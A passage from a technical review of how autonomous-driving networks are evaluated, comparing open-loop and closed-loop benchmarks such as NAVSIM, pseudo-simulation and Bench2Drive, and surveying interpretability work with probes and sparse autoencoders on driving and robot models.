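Human judgement doesn't show whether such measures predict crashes. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this in closed loop in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They ran the same driving system with each of 16 laser-based detectors on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense CARLA traffic. They then calculated how closely each measure correlated with the number of collisions and with a driving score that combines progress and rule violations.

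| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between the two planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the ends of the two planned paths | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The last two measures compare the path planned from the true objects with the path planned from the detected ones. They were the worst predictors of collisions, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. Giving more weight to nearby objects, a much simpler change, raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.96, though it lowered the correlation with the driving score.

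Schreier and colleagues tested only 16 detectors with one planner, so the exact order of the measures is uncertain, and they did not test PKL itself. Still, their results put the burden of proof on those who favor planner-based measures. The results are also consistent with those of Sadeghi and colleagues, because NDS can predict well which of several detectors will lead to more crashes over 36 routes even if a single drive with a very high NDS ends in a crash.

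### Measures without a planner

Several newer measures don't use a planner and instead score each error using the positions of the object and the car. Suppose a truck occupies the road from 20 to 30 m ahead. One detector places it at 18 to 28 m and another at 22 to 32 m. Both boxes overlap with the truck equally well, so a measure based on overlap rates them the same. But the second box makes the first 2 m of the truck look like free road. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses this distinction to separate safe from unsafe errors, and counts missed objects and overestimated distances as typically unsafe. *EPSM* (2025) similarly objects that the usual measure of lane detection, deviation in metres, ignores the vehicle and the scene.

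*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each box fully covers the object as seen from the car and is no further away than the object, then averages the result with NDS. In the group's earlier closed-loop simulations, this combined score correlated at 0.93 with the collision rate, compared with 0.81 for NDS alone and 0.70 for average precision.

They also trained an end-to-end driving network, SparseDrive, to give more weight to the near side of each object. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, and its NDS fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer who selected networks by NDS would have rejected the version with the lower collision rate. This collision rate comes from comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, so it doesn't establish that the network would crash less often in closed loop.

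Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express each error as the effort needed to deal with it. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake. If the object moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

(closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

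With a closing speed of 15 m/s and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a missed car 50 m ahead requires braking at 2.5 m/s², which is fairly comfortable. A missed car 20 m ahead requires 7.3 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The score for a missed object is the highest required deceleration while the detector misses it, and Kaul and colleagues treat 4 m/s² or more as critical.

A phantom object's score is the average deceleration it requires multiplied by how long it lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. One phantom required braking at only about 1.5 m/s² but lasted 12 seconds and scored 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted 1.5 seconds and scored 9.5 m/s.

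On two large datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the critical thresholds. The true share of harmless errors may be higher, because the calculation checks whether a collision is physically possible but ignores lanes and road boundaries. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were not in the test car's path, and half were more than 20 m to the side.

A braking score can overstate how hard an object is to avoid, even when the object is directly ahead. In one scene, the detector missed a car in the same lane for 38 frames. The score reached its maximum of 10 m/s², but a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough to avoid the car. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using their scores to choose which errors to examine further, not to replace closed-loop tests.

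## Driving benchmarks that score plans without running them

Many end-to-end networks output a planned path for the next few seconds, so developers can score the path instead of a list of detected obstacles. They often score it without letting the network drive, because a closed-loop test takes hours per network and a simulator's images can differ from a real camera's. The main question about such scores is how well they predict closed-loop driving.

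### Distance from the recorded path

Displacement error, the traditional measure, is the average distance between the planned positions and those of a human or other expert driver at the same moments. The version in *iPad* (2025) uses four moments over two seconds. A plan that is 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.6 m from the expert's positions at those moments has an error of 0.7 m.

Measuring a plan's error as its distance from the recorded path treats that path as the only correct one. If the human driver waited behind a van and the network plans to overtake it safely, the error is large. The measure also ignores the surroundings, so a plan that hits a parked car can have a small error.

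Two papers from 2023 damaged the measure's reputation. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network with no camera or laser input, only data on the car's own motion, such as its speed and past path. On the nuScenes street scenes, its average error was about 20% lower than that of networks that had those inputs. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) confirmed that the car's own motion dominates such results and attributed this to imbalance in the dataset. About three quarters of the scenes show simple straight driving, in which the human driver usually carried on as before.

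The other finding came from nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old drove better in closed loop than every learned planner tested, although the learned planners were better at predicting the human driver's path. The comparison may favour the old planner because, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out, nuPlan's simulated vehicles follow a similar rule, so the planner's assumptions about other drivers fit unusually well.

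### NAVSIM's four-second plans

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps the recorded images but scores what would happen if the car followed the plan.

1. The network receives camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It can also use laser scans. It returns one path for the next four seconds.
2. A simple model of the car follows this path, and a controller corrects the steering and speed ten times per second. The network receives no new images and can't change its plan.
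3. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does.
4. The program computes five partial scores and combines them:

score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

"Collision" is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. "Road" is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. "Progress" compares the distance the car covers with the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover if it knew every object's true position. "Margin" is 0 if the car would soon hit something by continuing at the same speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. "Comfort" depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

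A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92. The score falls to 0.5 if the plan brings the car too close to another car, and to zero if it hits that car. A car that stays stopped when it could have driven on can still score 7/12, or 0.58.

NAVSIM excludes scenes in which a car could score above 0.8 by keeping its speed and heading, and scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, often because of labelling errors. About 12,000 test scenes remain. On these, a network with only the car's own motion as input scored 65.6 out of 100, compared with about 84 for networks with cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers. The benchmark therefore reveals the weakness of planning from the car's motion alone, which nuScenes had hidden. By January 2026, the best result in *Driving on Registers* (2026) was 94.6, almost equal to the human score.

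A network can score close to a human without driving as well as one. Every test starts from a position that a human driver chose, so the network never has to recover from its own mistakes. Replayed traffic also makes aggressive driving look safer than it is. If the plan cuts in front of another car, that car keeps its recorded speed, and if it then hits the network's car from behind, the collision doesn't count against the plan.

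NAVSIM tested its score by running 151 planners on 396 scenes in nuPlan. For each of the five types of planner, the score tracked closed-loop results better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. Agreement improved when the closed-loop test was more like the open-loop test, with runs of 4 seconds instead of 15, or with replanning twice per second instead of ten times. All the planners received the true positions of objects, so the experiment didn't cover errors in reading images.

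### Bench2Drive's Driving Score

Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, consists of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Each is about 150 m long and contains one dangerous situation, such as a difficult merge or a need for emergency braking. The network plans continually, and the other vehicles react to the car. For each route, the Driving Score is

percentage of the route completed × penalty × penalty × …

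with one penalty factor for every violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. The network's final score is the average over all routes. The success rate, reported alongside it, is the share of routes with a perfect score.

CARLA's rules also penalise slow driving. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive leaves this penalty out of the Driving Score and reports speed separately as "Efficiency". The network Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under CARLA's rules and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's.

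### Pseudo-simulation

The second version of NAVSIM tests whether a network can recover from a position the human driver never reached. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) calls the method pseudo-simulation because it imitates a closed loop with images prepared in advance.

1. Before testing any network, they build a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene. From it they render camera views around the place the human had reached after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side and at intervals of 5 m along the road.
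2. The network plans four seconds from the recorded images, and the program scores the plan and notes where the car ends up. Other vehicles now react to the car according to a simple rule.
3. The network makes a new four-second plan from each rendered view, and the program scores these plans too.
4. The program averages the scores from step 3, giving most weight to the views closest to where the car ended up in step 2. It then multiplies this average by the score from step 2.

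A view at distance d metres from the car's endpoint has the weight exp(−d²/0.2). A view half a metre away therefore counts 29% as much as one at the endpoint, and a view one metre away counts less than 1% as much. If the first plan ends to the left of the human's position, the final score depends mainly on how well the network performs from there.

| Test | When the network plans | Other vehicles | Images |
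|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | Once | Don't affect the score | Recorded |
| NAVSIM | Once, for 4 seconds | Repeat recorded movements | Recorded |
| Pseudo-simulation | Once from the recorded view and once from each rendered view | React by a simple rule | Recorded and rendered |
| Bench2Drive | Throughout the route | React to the car | Simulated |

Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation with eight-second closed-loop runs for 83 planners in nuPlan. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single plan without the rendered views. Pseudo-simulation needed about 13 plans per scene, while the closed loop needed 80. Rendering the views takes one to two hours of computing per scene, but they can be reused for every network.

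These 83 planners also worked from true positions, so Cao and colleagues checked the rendered images separately. A network trained only on real images scored 62.3 on the recorded views, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views, and 44.2 on rendered views from displaced positions. Rendering alone made little difference, so most of the drop to 44.2 probably comes from the displacement.

The second version is much harder than the first. In March 2026 the best camera-based network on its public leaderboard scored 54.5. That network's plans kept to the lane in 94.8% of the recorded scenes but in only 56.0% of the rendered ones.

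According to Cao and colleagues, pseudo-simulation also exposes more kinds of failure than ordinary closed-loop runs. But some of these failures may never occur in driving, because they start from positions the network might not reach. The weighting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the nearest rendered view can be more than 2 m ahead of or behind the car's endpoint. The method also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalising a sensible detour around an obstacle, but it can hide a real mistake.

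### Eight methods on two benchmarks

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results to test whether NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive's Driving Score. Eight of the 15 methods they considered had both scores.

| Method | NAVSIM score | Collision part | Progress part | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
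| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Driving Score was 0.90. For the progress part alone it was 0.83, and for the collision part only 0.45. The collision correlation is low partly because seven of the eight methods have collision scores between 97.8 and 98.6, so tiny differences determine their order.

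Wang and colleagues compared displacement error with Driving Score for seven methods, scored under the stricter CARLA rules, and report a rank correlation of −0.36. A perfect predictor would give −1, because a smaller error should go with a higher Driving Score. However, the seven pairs of values in their table give about −0.14. With so few methods, neither correlation can be distinguished from chance.

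SafeDrive is the main exception to the pattern. It has the best collision score and the third-best NAVSIM score, but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which they say raises the NAVSIM score but lowers the closed-loop score through penalties for slow driving. Their own data don't fit this well, because SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both have higher Driving Scores. The Driving Scores in the table also follow Bench2Drive's rules, which exclude the speed penalty. Excessive caution could still lower the score if the car got stuck and failed to finish its routes, but showing that would require data from the individual runs. The result may also be partly due to chance, since Wang and colleagues mention that CARLA scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model.

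With only eight methods, these correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the true correlation behind the 0.90 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The range for the collision part extends from below zero to almost 0.9, so it's unclear whether progress is the better predictor. The 0.90 is also high largely because the three weakest methods come last on both benchmarks, in the same order. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.6. A developer choosing between strong networks would therefore get less help from the NAVSIM score than the 0.90 suggests.

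Wang and colleagues also propose a simpler score, the product of the collision, road and progress parts, which again correlates at 0.90. Several other combinations they tried do too, which mainly shows that eight methods are too few to tell the formulas apart. They calculate the product from averages over the whole test set, but *S2Planner* (2026) warns that such averages can't reproduce the real NAVSIM score, because the parts have to be multiplied scene by scene.

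NAVSIM provides real recordings for training and Bench2Drive provides simulated ones, so a method's two scores generally come from two networks with the same design but different training. The correlation between the scores is therefore evidence more about designs than about any one trained network.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *DriveE2E* by scoring the same trained networks on the same scenes in both open loop and closed loop. They rebuilt 15 real intersections in CARLA and filled them with recorded traffic, which did not react to the car even in the closed-loop runs.

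| Network | Displacement error (m) | Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no camera) | 8.36 | 29.0 | 1% |
| TCP | 2.56 | 48.5 | 10% |
| UniAD | 1.08 | 77.6 | 47% |
| MomAD | 0.98 | 61.0 | 30% |
| VAD | 0.89 | 62.3 | 35% |

AD-MLP, the network by Zhai and colleagues that had done so well on nuScenes, had by far the largest error at busy intersections and also drove worst there, so part of the trouble with displacement error comes from easy test scenes. But the network with the smallest error was not the best driver. UniAD had a larger error than VAD and MomAD but a much higher Driving Score.

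### One family of models at Waymo

The robotaxi company Waymo found much closer agreement by comparing networks that differ only in scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one design, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on recordings from about 447,000 hours of driving. The models predict how the car and other road users will move, and their open-loop loss is low when they assign high probability to what actually happened.

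Baniodeh and colleagues then briefly retrained models from this series to follow a given route and ran them in simulation for 30 seconds per scene. Some of the simulated road users repeated recorded movements and others reacted. As training computing power increased, the open-loop loss and the number of closed-loop failures fell along similar curves. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and suggest that earlier studies found less agreement because those studies compared networks that differed in many ways at once.

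The definition of failure makes agreement more likely, though. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled significantly more or less far than the human driver. The two distance conditions measure how closely the model imitates the human, as the loss does. Baniodeh and colleagues also used closed-loop runs to adjust the models until all were about equally assertive, so the open-loop loss didn't have to predict differences in assertiveness. The models received a processed description of the scene, with positions, lanes and traffic lights, so the study doesn't show whether the result holds for networks that work from images.

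This study tested only one design, so it can't show that the relationship fails between designs, although Wang and colleagues cite it for that claim.

### Faults in the closed-loop score

Defenders of open-loop scores can reply that the closed-loop score is a flawed standard to judge them by. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often overrides the network being tested. The controller calculates one steering angle from the network's planned path and another towards the next target on the route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off course. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of all frames.

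They switched this behaviour off and repeated the test for two well-known networks on ten routes. They then also corrected the spacing of the route targets. UniAD's targets had typically been 65 m ahead of the car, compared with 5 m in the training data.

| Driver | Default score | Network always steers | Route targets also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
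| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | – | – |

The last driver ignores its surroundings, moves at 5 metres per second and steers towards the route target. It scored within 5 points of both networks, which suggests that the default score on these ten routes mostly reflected route-following. Much of UniAD's score came from the controller. The controller also steered the car back to the route, which shielded UniAD from the consequences of its errors. The main reason to test in closed loop is to expose a network to those consequences.

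The corrections also matter on the full benchmark, not just on the ten routes. In the published results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD scores 45.8 and VAD 42.4. With both corrections, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured 37.6 for UniAD and 46.2 for VAD, which reverses their order. UniAD would still have the lowest Driving Score of the eight methods, so this correction alone wouldn't change the correlation of 0.90. Of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller.

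Bench2Drive's separate comfort score mainly measured how long the car stood still, because it divides each run into one-second pieces and a stationary car passes every piece. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97.

A low correlation with Bench2Drive therefore doesn't always mean the open-loop score is flawed. But developers can correct a controller or a comfort formula without giving up the closed loop. NAVSIM can't show how a network responds to its own errors unless it gives the network new images, as pseudo-simulation partly does.

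### Ranking networks and finding failures

Like the correlations that Codevilla and colleagues calculated, these comparisons show how well a score ranks networks, but not where a given network will fail. An open-loop score can help locate failures only if a network scores low in the same scenes where it fails in closed-loop driving.

An open-loop test can rank networks correctly without identifying the scenes where they crash. Suppose engineers test two networks on the same 100 scenes. In open loop, network P scores badly on scenes 1 to 10 and network Q on scenes 1 to 20. In closed loop, P crashes on scenes 91 to 100 and Q on scenes 81 to 100. The open-loop test correctly ranks P as the better driver, but an engineer who simulated only the scenes with bad scores would find none of the crashes.

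NAVSIM and Bench2Drive have no scenes in common, so comparing their results can't show whether open-loop and closed-loop scores agree on a given scene. The nuPlan experiments and *DriveE2E* scored the same scenes both ways, but they compare averages for whole planners. Ul Haq and colleagues compared individual scenarios for a fixed network and found rank correlations below 0.5, although they used average steering error rather than a score like NAVSIM's.

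A zero on a NAVSIM scene is still a useful lead, because it identifies particular images from which the network planned to leave the road or hit something within four seconds. The car might avoid this in practice, since the network would replan several times per second and can correct a bad plan before the dangerous part. NAVSIM can also miss a slow drift that takes longer than four seconds to become dangerous. Its scene selection may make this worse, since it removes the uneventful straight roads where a drift could build up unnoticed.

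A closed-loop average also hides where a network fails, but the individual runs reveal it. A network with a success rate of 70% on Bench2Drive has failed on 66 known routes, each with a recording of what went wrong. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the benchmark has five routes for each of 44 types of scenario so that developers can examine each type separately. Five routes are enough to notice a type on which the network always fails, but too few to measure a failure rate. The routes also cover only situations that the benchmark's designers thought of. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a newer benchmark, Fail2Drive, that pairs familiar situations with altered ones. Strong networks sometimes did much worse on the altered versions, a weakness that their average scores had hidden.

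Of the methods that avoid full simulation, pseudo-simulation provides the most information about where a network fails. Its individual scores show which displaced positions the network plans a safe path from, like a coarse version of the map Chakraborty and Bansal computed for the taxiing aircraft. However, it covers at most about 20 positions per scene and evaluates only the next four seconds from each. It also doesn't show what inside the network caused a failure. Researchers have to look for the cause in the activations, for example with sparse autoencoders trained on NAVSIM models.

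## Reading the internal activations of driving networks

Neuron coverage doesn't measure what the neurons represent. Other researchers study what a driving network's activations represent and whether they reveal the situations in which the network will fail, which would let engineers find failure regions without driving the car in a simulator. Most of this work dates from 2026, and much of it starts from failures already found in a simulator or a recording. It therefore matters whether a study used activations to find a failure or only to help explain one.

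### A classifier for a bend in the road

A verification tool needs an exact description of the inputs it should cover. People can easily see that a road bends strongly to the right, but nobody can define this as limits on pixel values. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng et al., 2019) uses a small second network to recognise such features. The paper studies an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there.

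1. People label training images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right.
2. A small classifier learns to predict this label from the activations in one of the Audi network's last layers.
3. A verification tool searches for activations in that layer that make the classifier answer "bends right" while the network steers far to the left.

The tool can ignore all the earlier layers, which may contain millions of neurons, because the image affects the classifier's output and the steering only through the activations in this one layer. If no activations produce the dangerous combination, no image can produce it.

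Most combinations of activations never occur on a road. Cheng and colleagues could compute guaranteed bounds for each neuron from the range of possible pixel values, but those bounds also cover images of pure noise. Experts rejected the resulting counterexamples as unrealistic. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values on the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. These ranges were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded how much the values of neighbouring neurons differed.

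An invented example shows why the differences help. Suppose the layer has two neurons, u and v, and the network steers 10 × (u − v) degrees to the right. The classifier outputs "bends right" if u is at least 0.6. On the training images, u lies between 0 and 1, and v between 0 and 1.2. If the tool uses only these ranges to check that the network never steers 5 degrees or more to the left in a right-hand bend, it finds the counterexample u = 0.6 and v = 1.2, where the network steers 6 degrees to the left. But if v never exceeds u by more than 0.3 on the training images, the tool can add this limit. The network then can't steer more than 3 degrees to the left, which proves the property. The tool still can't prove that the network never steers straight ahead in such a bend, because u = v = 0.6 is within all the limits.

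The results for the Audi network were similar. Cheng and colleagues proved that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but they couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on. They suspect a weakness in the network, but the failed proof doesn't locate one, because a counterexample is a set of activations and there may be no image that produces it.

The successful proof doesn't cover images in which the classifier misses a right-hand bend, so the guarantee weakens as the classifier's miss rate rises. The proof also holds only for activations within bounds taken from one stretch of motorway, and another road could produce activations outside them. Cheng and colleagues propose a monitor that raises a warning when this happens during driving.

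Some descriptions were impossible to learn. A classifier for vehicles in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network's last layers discard information that doesn't affect its output. This limits the properties that the method can express, but it also helps explain the network's behaviour, because if the last layers contain no information about a car in the next lane, the network's choice of where to drive can't depend on that car.

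### Probes for the positions of nearby cars

Researchers call a small classifier of this kind a probe when they use it to test what information a network's activations hold. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes to examine how three driving models represent the vehicles around them. One model learned to copy human drivers, another learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the third, SMART, predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three receive lists of positions, speeds and road points instead of images, so the results don't cover errors in interpreting camera images.

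Jeon and colleagues divided a 100-metre square around the car into an 8 by 8 grid of cells, each 12.5 m wide. They trained probes on a model's activations to predict which cell a nearby vehicle would occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later, and other probes to predict the car's own position. Because you can tell a lot about where a vehicle will be in a second from current positions and speeds, they also trained probes on the raw inputs for comparison.

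The probes were scored with the F1 measure, which is high when most of a probe's predictions are right and it finds most of the true cases. For the copying model, the score was above 50% for the car's own position but below 10% for other vehicles. The score is an average over all the cells, and the rarely occupied ones pull it down, so a score below 10% doesn't mean that nine out of ten predictions were wrong. But the activations added little to the raw inputs. With the largest training set, they raised the score for other vehicles by 6 percentage points at 1 second and by less than 2 points at 4 seconds.

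Jeon and colleagues then looked at simulated runs that ended in a collision, comparing the probe's output shortly before the crash with its average over whole runs. For the copying model, the probe's predictions stayed weak and scattered until the final second, when it was too late to avoid the other vehicle. If the model had anticipated the danger, the predictions would have concentrated near the car 3 or 4 seconds before the crash. The trial-and-error model showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too few cases to analyse.

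This is a plausible explanation of the crashes, but Jeon and colleagues did not report the same analysis for close encounters that ended safely. If the predictions also come late in those, late prediction doesn't distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones. The grid is also coarse for this purpose, since a collision and a near miss can fall in the same cell. And the simulator had found all these failures before anyone examined the activations.

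They found another weakness by removing random vehicles from 10,000 scenes, which should make driving easier or leave it unchanged. When all other vehicles were removed, the models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. The training recordings contain few lone cars, so the models had probably learned to rely on other vehicles, even those irrelevant to their route. The effect shrank as the training set grew. Here, too, the simulator exposed the problem, and the probes helped only afterwards. In one example, the probe for the car's own path no longer reflected the goal after a crash when the car was alone, but still did when other vehicles were present.

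The most direct use of the activations was to change them. A linear probe has a list of weights for each cell, and adding those weights to a vehicle's activations moves the predicted position towards that cell:

new activations = old activations + α × (average of the cell's weights over the four time horizons)

The constant α sets the strength of the change. Jeon and colleagues applied the change in an early layer and used another probe in a later layer to read out the car's own planned path. In some scenes they moved another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid that vehicle. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

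| Model | Plan adapted to a changed prediction | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies human drivers | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Trial and error | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The predictions affect the plan in many cases, and a wrong prediction can cause a bad plan. There is less evidence that corrections help, with only 34 cases across the three models. Jeon and colleagues tried random changes as a control in only a few examples, and some of those changes also altered the plan. They judged success by what the second probe read from the activations and did not let the car drive on with the corrected prediction, so it's unknown how many collisions the corrections would have prevented.

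### Suppressing features in a planning network

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, whereas a probe can only test for information that a researcher thought to label. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a list of activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the activations from them. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to just one thing, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

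In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied the technique to iPad and GTRS, two networks that score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS predicts a separate score for each part of the NAVSIM score, such as progress or avoiding collisions. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the layer just before the scoring, where one list of numbers summarises the scene and one candidate path.
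2. Train the autoencoder on these lists. For GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard used 256 features and kept only the 64 most active ones for each path.
3. Work out what the features represent by looking at the scenes that activate them most and at the parts of the image that contribute to them.
4. Set one feature at a time to its average value and measure how much each predicted score changes.
5. Set features that seem harmful to zero and run the benchmark again.

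Step 3 produced recognisable descriptions of scenes, with some groups of features responding to intersections and others to straight roads or to a vehicle ahead. In step 4, a feature for a vehicle close ahead also affected the predicted score for obeying traffic lights, which is a questionable connection. Cars often queue at red lights, so the network had probably learned to use the queue as evidence of a red light.

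This lead from the activations suggests testing the network at a red light with no car waiting, or behind a slow car at a green light. Motzkus and Bernhard did not run such tests. GTRS already scored 0.999 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights in the benchmark, so either the weakness does no harm or the benchmark has too few scenes that would expose it. They also found that iPad's activations did not change when they removed the rear camera. That could matter when a fast car approaches from behind during a lane change, but they did not test this either.

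For step 5, they chose three features of GTRS. One had a negative influence on several predicted scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it and also influenced several scores. They don't describe what the features represent or in which scenes the features cause trouble.

| Score | With the autoencoder | With three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (extended NAVSIM score) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
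| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No collisions caused by the car | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, which lowered the score, and part of the gain only made up for that loss. Without the autoencoder, GTRS scored 0.524, so the improvement over the original network is about 0.07, not 0.10. Inserting an autoencoder can also change the score in either direction when no features are suppressed. A larger one, with 1,024 features, raised it to 0.552, while one with 128 features lowered it to 0.418. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report results for suppressing three other influential features, which would show how much the choice of features mattered.

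The network also became more cautious, making less progress and replacing some fast, risky paths with slower ones. It is unclear whether this makes it safer on the road. Motzkus and Bernhard refer to better closed-loop behaviour but measured the gain only on NAVSIM, in open loop.

### How much the features depend on the image

A planning network can do well on recorded scenes by relying on the car's own motion, as the camera-free network by Zhai and colleagues did. The features of such a network might describe little more than speed and route. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true of their own network, which receives a front camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds and an instruction to go left, straight or right.

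One study trained an autoencoder with 384 features on a driving network's activations and grouped the features that tended to be active together. Four large groups emerged: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The most active group matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. Since the instruction is one of the network's inputs, the match shows that the features are orderly, but not that they contain information from the camera.

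To separate the effects of the inputs, Gagvani and colleagues combined each of 9,000 images with all three instructions and two histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving steadily at about 6 m/s. They ran the network on all 54,000 combinations and calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on another. For example, an oncoming car matters more if the instruction is to turn left.

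| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Instruction and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and instruction together | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image alone explains 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explain another 18.5%. Both figures would be zero if the features depended only on the instruction and the past motion. The network therefore uses the camera image and combines it with the other inputs.

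The figures don't show that the network uses the camera well enough. The shares depend on which combinations of inputs were chosen, and these include unlikely ones, such as an instruction to turn left where there is no road to the left. A wider range of speeds would probably have given past motion a larger share. Variation is also a poor measure of importance. A feature that responds only to a child running into the road would be inactive for almost every image, so it would add almost nothing to the image's share, but it could determine whether the car stops in time.

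Gagvani and colleagues got more specific evidence by editing images. They used an image generator to make 615 changes to road scenes, such as turning a green light red or adding a stop sign, and kept the other inputs fixed. In one example, the red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, a clearly visible new stop sign barely shortened the path, which could be a dangerous failure. Comparing the planned paths with and without the sign is enough to find this failure, much as DeepTest compares steering angles before and after adding rain, so the features would be needed only to explain it.

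It isn't clear that the features that respond to a hazard also influence braking. Gagvani and colleagues took the features that responded most to edits that should make the car stop, then increased each one by hand to see whether the planned braking changed in the expected direction. It did in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Many features that respond to a red light or a pedestrian therefore have little to do with how hard the network plans to brake.

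The features helped improve the network somewhat. A small additional network used them to correct the scores of candidate paths, which reduced the average distance from the human driver's path by 3.44%, or about 5 cm. The same correction using the ordinary activations achieved 80% of that gain, so the autoencoder itself contributed about a centimetre. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that their whole evaluation is open-loop.

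### Warnings before a failure

Activations might predict a failure even if nobody can explain them. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They ran it 500 times in a simulator on ten household tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove. It completed the task in 51.6% of the runs and ran out of time in the rest.

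A simple classifier was trained to predict the outcome from the activations of the last 40 steps. Its AUROC is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. On new runs, the AUROC was 0.80 with ordinary activations and 0.81 with features from a sparse autoencoder.

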